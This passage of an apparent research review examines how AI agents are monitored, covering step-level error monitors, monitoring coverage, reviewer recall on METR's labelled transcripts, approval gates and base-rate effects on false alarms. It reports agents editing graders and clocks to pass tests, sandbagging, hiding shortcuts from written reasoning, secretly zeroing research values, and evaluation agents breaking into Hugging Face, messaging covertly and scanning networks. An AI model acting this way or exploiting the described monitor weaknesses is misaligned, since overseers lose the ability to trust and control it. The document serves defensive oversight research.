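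Zhang and colleagues needed runs with known errors to train and test a monitor, so they assembled about 2,300 runs from three existing multi-agent frameworks. The tasks were mathematics, coding and what they call agentic tasks, which involve looking things up and using tools. They kept a successful run as a clean example only if it had the right answer, no invalid tool calls and no step that strayed from its stated goal. They made some of the failed runs by inserting an error into a clean one and letting the agents continue, and discarded the result if the agents recovered. For runs that had failed naturally, language models proposed which step was decisive, and other models voted on whether the error there was real, substantial, decisive and the earliest.

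The monitor, AgentForesight-7B, is a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) further trained in two stages. The first stage uses pairs of records that differ by a single step. One record ends just before the decisive error, where the monitor should let the run continue, and the other ends just after it, where the monitor should raise an alarm. The second stage rewards the monitor for naming the right agent and a step close to the actual error. A monitor trained in a single stage learned to declare every record safe.

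The test used the 15% of the collection held back from training. Exact-F1, the main measure, combines recall and precision into one score out of 100 and counts an alarm as correct only if it names the exact step. The other measure is the average number of steps between the alarm and the true error.

| | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
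| Exact-F1, all tasks | 66.4 | 46.6 | 27.4 | 21.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.4 | 50.3 | 24.4 | 10.4 |
| Coding | 78.9 | 49.3 | 10.8 | 38.2 |
| Agentic tasks | 48.7 | 41.8 | 40.7 | 14.0 |
| Average distance from the error, in steps | 0.59 | 1.77 | 2.67 | 2.75 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the strongest of the general models, which also included Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5. It found the exact step in 54.0% of the failed runs, close to AgentForesight-7B's 59.5%, but it raised at least one false alarm in 43.2% of the clean runs, compared with 2.4% for AgentForesight-7B. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply that about 75% of AgentForesight-7B's alarms named the right step, compared with about 41% of DeepSeek's. Training seems to have taught the small model mainly when not to raise an alarm. This is valuable in a monitor that gives a verdict after every step, because each verdict could interrupt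 work that is going well.

AgentForesight-7B's lead is smallest, at 7 points, on the agentic tasks, which are the closest to what deployed agents do. Unlike its competitors, it also had the advantage of training on runs built the same way as the test runs. None of the competitors is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Zhang and colleagues address the first of these concerns with an outside benchmark, Who&When. AgentForesight-7B named the exact step of the error in 57.7% of cases, and the best competitor, GPT-4.1, did so in 38.1%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the percentages can't all share one denominator. They fit 15 correct out of 26 for AgentForesight-7B and 16 out of 43 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model that scored 37.2%. If those are the real counts, perhaps because the score leaves out runs where the model raised no alarm, these two models located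 about the same number of errors and AgentForesight-7B only made fewer wrong guesses. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so it can't measure false alarms on clean ones.

In the wrong-town example, which is one of their own cases, the search agent returned Horwich instead of Bolton at step 3. AgentForesight-7B identified the right agent but placed the error at step 5. Gemini-3-Flash raised an alarm too early, at the manager's planning in step 2, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro classified the whole run as safe.

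For an operator worried about misconduct, the main limitation is that the labels mark decisive errors, which are failures at the task. Zhang and colleagues use "safe" to mean a run that succeeded without such an error. An agent that installs forbidden software on the way to a correct answer has made no decisive error, so a monitor trained on these labels is unlikely to flag it. The results show that a small, specialised monitor can follow a run step by step and locate mistakes with few false alarms. It is not known whether the same training would work for unauthorised actions, and enough labelled examples of those would be harder to find. The next section covers how well reviewers do on transcripts labelled for misconduct and whether an overseer is too lenient towards its own model.

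### How much of the work reaches the monitor

Coverage is the share of agents' activity that a monitor receives. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic in March 2026, and the exceptions were a few custom or local setups. An outside estimate a few months later put coverage lower for part of the company's traffic.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code and to the monitor's prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much agent activity the company monitored as of 21 July 2026. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that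 99.2% of internal traffic in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached the models through the Responses API, which other programs use to call them, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%. That estimate had considerable uncertainty in both directions and applied only to models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

The March and July figures do not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. The March system was for coding agents, and the July estimate for Codex is close to the March figure. But anyone who took the 99.9% as a figure for all of OpenAI's agents would have been badly misled.

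A monitor can't catch misconduct in activity it doesn't receive, so its coverage limits its recall. If it catches 83% of the misconduct it receives, as Anthropic's check did in its test, and receives 75% of the activity, it catches 0.83 × 0.75, or about 62%, of all misconduct. At 94% coverage, it catches 78%. These figures assume that misconduct is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. That is probably optimistic, because agents do unusual things in custom setups and experiments, where a standard monitor is also most likely to be missing.

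In the July incident at OpenAI, agents taking part in cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report says the company had disabled certain safeguards in those evaluations so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The report also maintains that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI reached that conclusion after the incident and has an interest in it. If that conclusion is right, the monitoring technology was good enough but was not in use where the agents were running.

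Rein and Kaufman also found that, when their exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In principle, this closes the most worrying gap, but the outside estimate covers only the July system, so the newer one has not been checked in the same way.

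### When written reasoning stops disclosing misconduct

Much of the monitoring described so far relies on agents writing down what they are about to do, and training can weaken that habit. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which this happened, in Dragan and Popa's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

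The misconduct was reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Google had penalised such shortcuts and had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) describes a model that mostly wrote less about its shortcuts as training went on. Hacking vocabulary became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

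A monitor that relied on the reasoning alone would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the model disclosed about 89. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, there were 126 at the end, of which the model disclosed about 80. The monitor would have recorded a decline of roughly 10%, while undisclosed shortcuts would have quadrupled from about 11 to about 46.

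In a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. The pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, therefore probably caused the drop in disclosure. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Even at the end, the model disclosed 64% of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning was still worthwhile, though it could not have caught more than that share.

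Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) doubts that this is enough. Baum considers an agent that receives a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. In a simple version, breaking a rule adds G to the reward, the monitor detects the violation with probability p, and the penalty is L. Breaking the rule then raises the agent's average reward whenever G is greater than p × L. If the monitor's recall (p) is 83%, the penalty has to be at least about 1.2 times the gain to remove the incentive, and if recall is 50%, at least twice the gain.

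The inequality also shows how training can go wrong. An agent can respond to the penalty by giving up violations or by lowering p, and the reward does not distinguish between the two, so more training may make the agent better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that similar incentives favour motivated reasoning, in which the model reasons towards the conclusion that is rewarded, even if nobody scores the reasoning. Google's comparison run is mild evidence against the most pessimistic reading, because the model kept disclosing its shortcuts when the penalty applied only to its results. But a model can disclose a shortcut and still justify it, so the run doesn't settle Baum's point about motivated reasoning. Baum accepts that better monitors help, but expects them to lead to a contest between monitor and agent that people must win every time.

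One response is to inspect a model's internals rather than rely on its text. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for doing this, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it in real time (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). The signal might persist when a model stops writing about its shortcuts. It might also fade if developers trained models against the probes, since Baum's argument applies to any imperfect monitor whose verdicts feed into the reward.

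Probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which a company renting a closed model normally does not have. The Cincinnati lab, which ran its agents on models from Google and Anthropic, could not have used probes. Such an operator can still compare what an agent wrote with the work it produced. Google could count the silent shortcuts only because they were visible in the solutions.

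## How often AI reviewers miss misconduct or raise false alarms

To measure how much misconduct a reviewer misses, researchers need transcripts in which they already know whether misconduct occurred. AgentForesight's labels mark only task failures. The evaluator METR (2025) built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection labelled for misconduct, and released it in October 2025.

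### METR's labelled transcripts

MALT holds 10,919 transcripts of agents working on 403 software and research tasks, mostly from the test suites METR uses to evaluate new models. The agents ran on 21 models. Most of the labels concern reward hacking and sandbagging. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill from its testers.

METR collected 103 transcripts of real reward hacking, in which an agent, unprompted, tried to get around a task's constraints. It found them by searching earlier runs for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", using models to help classify transcripts, and having people check every case. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to make a training script run faster instead passed off the original model as the newly trained one.

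The sandbagging in METR's collection is artificial. METR found no severe cases in its existing runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways and to keep any sign of this out of its code and answers. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have exposed the sandbagging, so METR had another model edit the reasoning. "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The collection contains 1,505 of these prompted transcripts. METR acknowledges that many are far more obvious than real sandbagging would probably be. In an experiment by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to some research it was helping with, replaced key values with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed this only when asked directly.

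To measure false alarms, METR also needed harmless transcripts. People read 1,014 and confirmed they were clean. Another 8,229 are only presumed clean, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels, or about 490, are wrong. That would be several times the number of real reward hacks in the collection, so METR tested its AI reviewers only on transcripts that people had read.

### What the reviewers caught

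METR's reviewers were ordinary language models with a fairly simple prompt. Software split each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk to show the model what the task was. The model gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it. METR chose the score threshold that would flag 5% of the harmless transcripts, because its staff thought they could check about that many by hand during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

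In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran these tests a year later with two of METR's original reviewers (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking in the rerun, and puts detection of sandbagging between 71% and 81%.

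Progress in AI over the year probably doesn't explain the improvement on reward hacking, because GPT-5 was also METR's best reviewer. The same model's score seems to have risen from about 87% to 98%. METR warned that its estimates were noisy because it had so few real hacks. The rerun may also have used only the public part of MALT, which excludes METR's private tasks.

The best result for detecting sandbagging hardly changed, although GPT-6 Astra is much stronger than any model METR had in 2025. One explanation is that some of these transcripts contain little for any reviewer to find. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning, its reviewers got worse at detecting sandbagging but stayed about as good at detecting reward hacking. A reward hack usually has to appear in the code, while a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. The evidence on reward hacking is weak, however, because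 METR had only a few reward hacks with visible reasoning. Making the reasoning vague, shorter or a mixture of languages had little effect, apparently because the reviewers could cope as long as the relevant thought was somewhere in it.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, produced no results because they refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt so that the studies would stay comparable, but they suspect that different wording would have worked. They are probably right, because *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used Opus 5 to review thousands of real coding sessions for Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Still, an operator who upgrades a reviewer could find that the new model refuses to review transcripts. The software around the reviewer should count a refusal as an unread transcript, since otherwise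 the agent's work will appear free of misconduct.

### What they missed

Every reviewer in the rerun caught one flagrant case of misconduct by OpenAI's o3. The agent had to build a system that solved programming-contest problems. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function to pass every submission. It wrote in its reasoning that this would give "a 100 % score without any network access."

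Hall and Thompson also report trickier cases that their reviewers missed, but reviewers sometimes miss plain ones too. In one MALT transcript, an agent that was supposed to speed up some code instead altered the clock so that the grader would measure a thousandth of the real running time. A comment in the code even described the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers". A reviewer's explanation can therefore be as wrong as its score, and this one would have reassured a person who read nothing else.

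Results on MALT probably overstate how well reviewers find reward hacks. Its 103 examples are the hacks that METR managed to find, partly by searching for telltale words. Hacks with ordinary scores and no suspicious vocabulary are likely to be under-represented, and a language model would presumably find those harder to catch too. Miss rates on artificial examples also depend on how researchers generate them. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the same monitor missed anywhere from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks across generation methods.

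*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of sandbagging detection than MALT. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging, even though it could examine the models' internals, train them further and test their behaviour. METR also advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging, because a skilled sandbagger may look just like a weaker model. Detecting it may require comparing results across many tasks. Similarly, *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) notes that a reviewer that reads one transcript at a time can miss covert sabotage and misuse campaigns.

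All of MALT's tasks are also tests, so Hall and Thompson added a second dataset of risky actions that agents took for real users. Overall, they conclude that AI reviewers detect a variety of misconduct fairly well, but that trying to catch every case means sifting through more and more false alarms. These results may get worse with newer agents, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening.

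### Why most flags can be wrong

A 5% false-positive rate was workable for METR because an evaluation produces a limited number of transcripts, but a company whose agents run all day has many more. Suppose it has a million transcripts, 1% of which contain misconduct, and a reviewer with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The reviewer correctly flags 8,000 of the 10,000 bad transcripts and misses the other 2,000, which nobody would find by checking flags. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 8,000 out of 57,500, or about 14%. One person spending ten minutes on each flag would need roughly five working years to check them all.

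The 1% figure is plausible for ordinary work. Zhang looked at 8,600 real coding sessions, most of them from a public collection called SWE-chat. In that collection, agents severely weakened checks on their own work in 1.9% of sessions and severely overstated their success in 1.8%.

In general, if a share p of transcripts is bad, and the reviewer has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

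This is easier to see with odds. Before the review, the odds that a transcript is bad are 1 to 99. A flag is strong evidence because it multiplies those odds by r/f, which is 0.80/0.05, or 16. But bad transcripts are so rare that the odds rise only to 16 to 99, which is the same 14%.

The table shows how the results change when misconduct is more or less common. The last column adds a second reviewer that rereads every flag and upholds 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones.

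| Share of transcripts with misconduct | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Precision | Precision after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% | 2.8% |

The number of false alarms is about the same in every row because almost all transcripts are harmless. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study, a precision of 40%. At the rates used here, that precision would require misconduct in about 4% of transcripts. An operator looking for something as rare as an agent breaking into another company should expect much lower precision.

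Raising the threshold would reduce false flags, but METR's reviewers rarely gave scores between the two ends of the scale, so a small change would often have had no effect. MALT is also too small to show whether a reviewer has a very low false-positive rate. Even if a reviewer flagged none of the 1,014 confirmed clean transcripts, its true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags per million clean transcripts.

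### What a second check can do

In the 1% row, the second check cuts false flags from 49,500 to 2,475 and correct flags from 8,000 to 7,200. That is a good trade for most operators. But the second reviewer checks only the transcripts that the first one flagged, so overall recall can only fall, here from 80% to 72%.

The assumption that the second check upholds only 5% of false flags is also optimistic, because one model has already mistaken these harmless transcripts for misconduct and another may well do the same. If it upheld 30% of them, precision would be 33% rather than 74%. A second check therefore works best when it differs from the first, for instance by using another model, a different question or more evidence. In Zhang's study, for example, Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then had to write the best case that the agent was innocent before deciding whether a severe verdict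 should stand.

More elaborate arrangements haven't clearly helped so far. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect subtle sabotage in AI safety research. Having models debate whether a project had been sabotaged was little or no better than using a single judge. Having many agents look for different kinds of sabotage did somewhat better, but the difference was within the noise.

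If the second reviewer is a person, they may also miss misconduct because real cases are rare. Voss, a blogger, recounts a visual search experiment that Jeremy Wolfe published in *Nature* in 2005. Trained observers missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% or more when they were rare, even when the experimenters had warned them about the effect. Reading transcripts is a different task, but someone who has dismissed fifty false flags in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. This is a reason to put an automated second check before the human one, which saves time and raises the share of real misconduct in what the person reads.

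### Counting misconduct without finding every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that the reviewers they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Both uses rely on the same flags, but an estimate needs only their total, which an operator can correct for known error rates.

In the example, the reviewer flags 5.75% of all transcripts. If the operator knows that the recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%, the share of bad transcripts is

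(flagged share − f) / (r − f) = (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%.

That is exactly right, although the operator still has no idea which 2,000 bad transcripts the reviewer missed.

When misconduct is rare, however, this calculation is very sensitive to f. If the true false-positive rate were 5.5% and the operator still believed it was 5%, the estimate would be about 1.7% instead of 1%. A better method is to have people check a random sample of the flags. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 57,500 flagged transcripts and find that 139 were flagged correctly. Then there are about 8,000 ± 1,200 correct flags in total. Dividing by the recall of 80% gives about 10,000 ± 1,500 bad transcripts. Finding every correctly flagged transcript would still require reading all 57,500.

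The estimate still requires knowing the recall, which is the number that artificial test cases measure least reliably. Comparisons over time are safer because they don't require knowing it. If the reviewer and the kind of work stay the same, a doubling of confirmed cases probably means that misconduct has doubled.

Zhang's figures are estimates of this sort, and they may be too low because the Transluce team tuned its reviewer to avoid false alarms in severe cases and found agents' omissions hard to detect. One user's sessions also accounted for almost half of the severe cases of agents weakening checks, so the 1.9% describes that collection of sessions better than it describes coding agents in general.

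### Whether a model is lenient towards its own kind

Many operators will want to use the same model to do the work and check it. The clearest evidence that this can go wrong comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated actions such as changing code and forwarding confidential emails. In one condition, the model saw the action in a fresh context, as material supplied by a user. In the others, it rated the action in the same conversation in which it appeared to have taken it. The action was identical, so any difference in the ratings had to come from how it was presented.

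Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it seemed to be their own. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction when the change seemed to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and 0 in the original conversation. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

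The bias also made ratings less informative. Khullar and colleagues measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen piece of working code above a randomly chosen piece of broken code. In a fresh context, this was 99%. It fell to 89–92% when the model rated its own code in the same conversation where it had written it, mainly because it rated broken code higher. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

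Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias arises mainly when an agent takes an action and then judges it in the same conversation. Developers may like that design because it is simple and cheaper to run, but they can largely avoid the bias by having the model review the transcript in a new context. The Cincinnati overseer already worked in a separate context, so this bias is unlikely to explain what it missed.

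Ordinary tests can miss the bias. When models rated code written by another model, the figure stayed at 99% even in the format that made the code look like their own. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of other models' transcripts could therefore conclude that it works well, and then deploy it to check its own work, which it judges badly. But Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

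Their experiment provides less evidence about an overseer that reads another copy's transcript in a fresh context. They measured how much a model's ratings changed between formats, so a model that was equally lenient towards itself in both would have shown no bias. The 99% figure suggests that any such leniency was small for code that either passes its tests or doesn't. It might be larger for judgements about whether an agent exceeded its authority, which leave more room for interpretation.

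Earlier research that Khullar and colleagues summarise gives some reason to worry that AI reviewers will overlook misconduct by the same model or a related one. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and that this ability was linked to a preference for it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025 that models also favour the output of related models. But a model that prefers a related model's writing may still notice its misconduct, and the preference can be partly deserved if the related model writes well.

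Hall and Thompson say they are beginning to study whether a company's models go easy on each other. The existing hints are hard to interpret. Reviewers based on Claude did rather poorly in METR's original tests, where all the prompted sandbagging came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR suspects that its prompt didn't suit them. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the OpenAI agents it was reviewing after the July incident, but it might have done the same with another company's agents. A proper test would have models from several companies review the same transcripts, including real misconduct by agents from each company. If reviewers are lenient towards their own company's agents, they should miss a larger share of those agents' misconduct than the difficulty of the transcripts can explain.

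## When detection comes early enough to prevent harm

A monitor can recognise misconduct and still be too late. The Cincinnati overseer correctly identified the unauthorised package, but the agent had installed it about 18 hours earlier. To prevent a harm, an operator has to meet this condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

Detection starts at the first sign that a monitor could have recognised and ends when a person or program raises an alarm. The decision stage follows and ends when somebody chooses to intervene. The stopping stage ends only when every agent involved has lost the ability to do the harm.

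### Damage in a minute, review after 18 hours

In Cincinnati, the first sign was the installation attempt at minute 3, and the command that overwrote the skill registry ran at minute 4, so the time to harm was about one minute. The researcher noticed the installation nine minutes after it began, decided at once and stopped the agent with a single word. Detection alone took nine times as long as the condition allowed, and the overseer's review took about a thousand times as long.

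Detection can be early enough to prevent one harm but too late to prevent another. The researcher was too late to save the registry but in time to prevent the cloud access that Cuadros and Maiga expected the agent to seek next. Some damage can also be repaired before it causes further harm. The lab could rebuild the registry, so after minute 4 further harm depended on whether anyone relied on it before the repair.

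Scheduled checks do badly against fast harms. Suppose a check runs every T minutes, the harm follows h minutes after the first sign, and deciding and stopping together take s minutes. If misconduct starts at a random moment, the chance that a check comes in time is

(h − s) / T,

provided that h − s lies between zero and T. With h at one minute and s at zero, a daily check has a 1 in 1,440 chance of preventing the harm, and an hourly check has a 1 in 60 chance. This chance multiplies the monitor's recall. A reviewer that recognises 95% of misconduct, but is in time for only a tenth of it, prevents less than 10%.

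### Approval before the action runs

An approval gate holds each action it checks until a verdict arrives, so the verdict always comes early enough to prevent harm. A checked action can cause harm only if the verdict is wrong. Both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can use a model as the gate. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts in this mode, called auto mode, on every plan.

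The delay per action is short but adds up. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured a median delay of 3.2 seconds for their approval system. At that rate, an agent that runs 500 commands would spend about 27 minutes waiting. The commercial products reduce the total delay by checking fewer actions. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit its own project without a check. Codex confines the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, and checks only requests to go beyond it.

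*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automatic review with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Only 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and each of those would have interrupted somebody if a human had to approve it. The approval model allowed 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer route after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

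False alarms are the main way monitoring disrupts useful work. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic found for Claude Code, an agent taking 500 actions would face about two wrong refusals on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. Claude Code limits the disruption by telling the agent why an action was refused and letting it try something else.

Retries also give a misbehaving agent more chances. If the gate misses 17% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's test, and each attempt is independent, three attempts give an agent a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts probably resemble each other, which would lower that figure. Both products therefore limit how many refusals an agent can get. Anthropic hands the session to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, and ends the process if no person is available. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation on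 the Codex approval model, Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

If the gate fails, these products normally block the action, which protects the user's files but can halt work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, replaced Claude Code's usual approval model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to give a verdict on any of the 197 actions that reached the second stage. With this model, the gate missed 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions, down from 10, but in another set of tasks it blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

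If permission checks interrupt users too often, users may switch them off or allow so much in advance that the checks no longer check anything. Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

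### How often approval models are wrong

Anthropic and OpenAI publish error rates for their approval models, and Yang and colleagues tested both products independently, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Test | Product | Bad actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real employee sessions | Claude Code | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, synthetic data leaks | Claude Code | 5.7% | not measured |
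| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overstepping | Codex | 9.7% | 0.9%, on real requests |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic hijacking attempts | Codex | 0.7% | as above |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| | Codex | 93% | 10% |
| | Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, permitted scope spelled out | Claude Code | 8% | 2% |
| | Codex | 20–26% | 3% |
| | Qwen Code | 20% | 2% |

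The independent results are much worse mainly because the tests differed. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases of dangerous behaviour, such as transferring data that the user had not meant to share. Yang and colleagues used 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of Claude Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

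The gates missed 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions when users' requests were vague, as they often are. Because a gate cannot enforce a rule it has never seen, these rates are weak evidence of how well the models judge clear cases. On the vague requests, Claude Code's gate blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, so a block multiplied the odds that an action was out of scope by only about 1.2. Codex's gate blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. The two products' figures aren't directly comparable, because each gate judged its own agent's actions. The figures are also unstable, since Claude Code's gate missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds of judging.

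Stating the permitted environment, owner and component reduced both kinds of error in all three products. Using a stronger model did not; Codex's usual approval model missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and a stronger one missed 82. When the agents also received the scope statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs, so the gate had none to block. However, Yang and colleagues wrote these statements from the answer key, and real users would leave out some details.

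Even with complete rules, two problems remained. First, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and a gate without access to earlier tool outputs cannot determine whose job it is. Across ten model settings tested with a common procedure, gates missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without those outputs and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its gate because attackers can plant instructions in them. Second, Codex's approval model sometimes approved actions that it had identified as unauthorised by the user, apparently because the damage looked small. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised.

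### Judging what a command does

The text of a command may not reveal its effects. `make clean` normally removes temporary build files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, therefore runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in a sandbox without network access, and gives an approval model a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

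The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked the agent to run secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with Claude Code's own gate and in 6.9% with Caper in its place. Both conditions used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the approval model, so the difference came from the information the model received. Using this model also means that the 62.7% is not the error rate of Claude Code as Anthropic ships it.

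The same experiment shows that undoing damage afterwards is a poor substitute for a gate. Another system, YoloFS, let each command finish, showed the agent a summary of the changes and relied on the agent to reverse anything harmful. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 tasks, but 35.3% of all tasks still ended in harm. On a second set of tasks, which included leaks of credentials, YoloFS left slightly more harm than having no approval.

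Caper could have suited the Cincinnati installation well because its report would have listed 107 new directories and an overwritten registry before either became permanent. The sandbox would have needed permission to download the software, and Wu and colleagues say that granting it is compatible with their method. Caper would not help with messages, payments or changes to other companies' systems, because restoring a snapshot cannot reverse them. An attacker could also write a tool that does no harm in the sandbox but causes damage later.

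### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

When there is no gate, prevention depends on an alarm and somebody's response to it. The agents can work at full speed, and monitoring them takes little effort until an alarm goes off. But if the monitor fails or nobody reads its alarms, the agents carry on, and the lack of reported problems looks like good behaviour. OpenAI was relying on such alarms in summer 2026.

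OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the agents that caused the trouble used an unreleased research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It reports that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

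The agents' unofficial communication began earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent left a note in OpenAI's internal package store asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

A board like this can form quickly. Wang and colleagues ran 70 agents on a small Claude model in separate containers on an offline network and left half of them without a key they needed. The first request for a key appeared 62 seconds after the first agent started. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests, and all 35 read other agents' posts.

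On 26 June, ExploitGym agents gained administrator access to the package store. The next day, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

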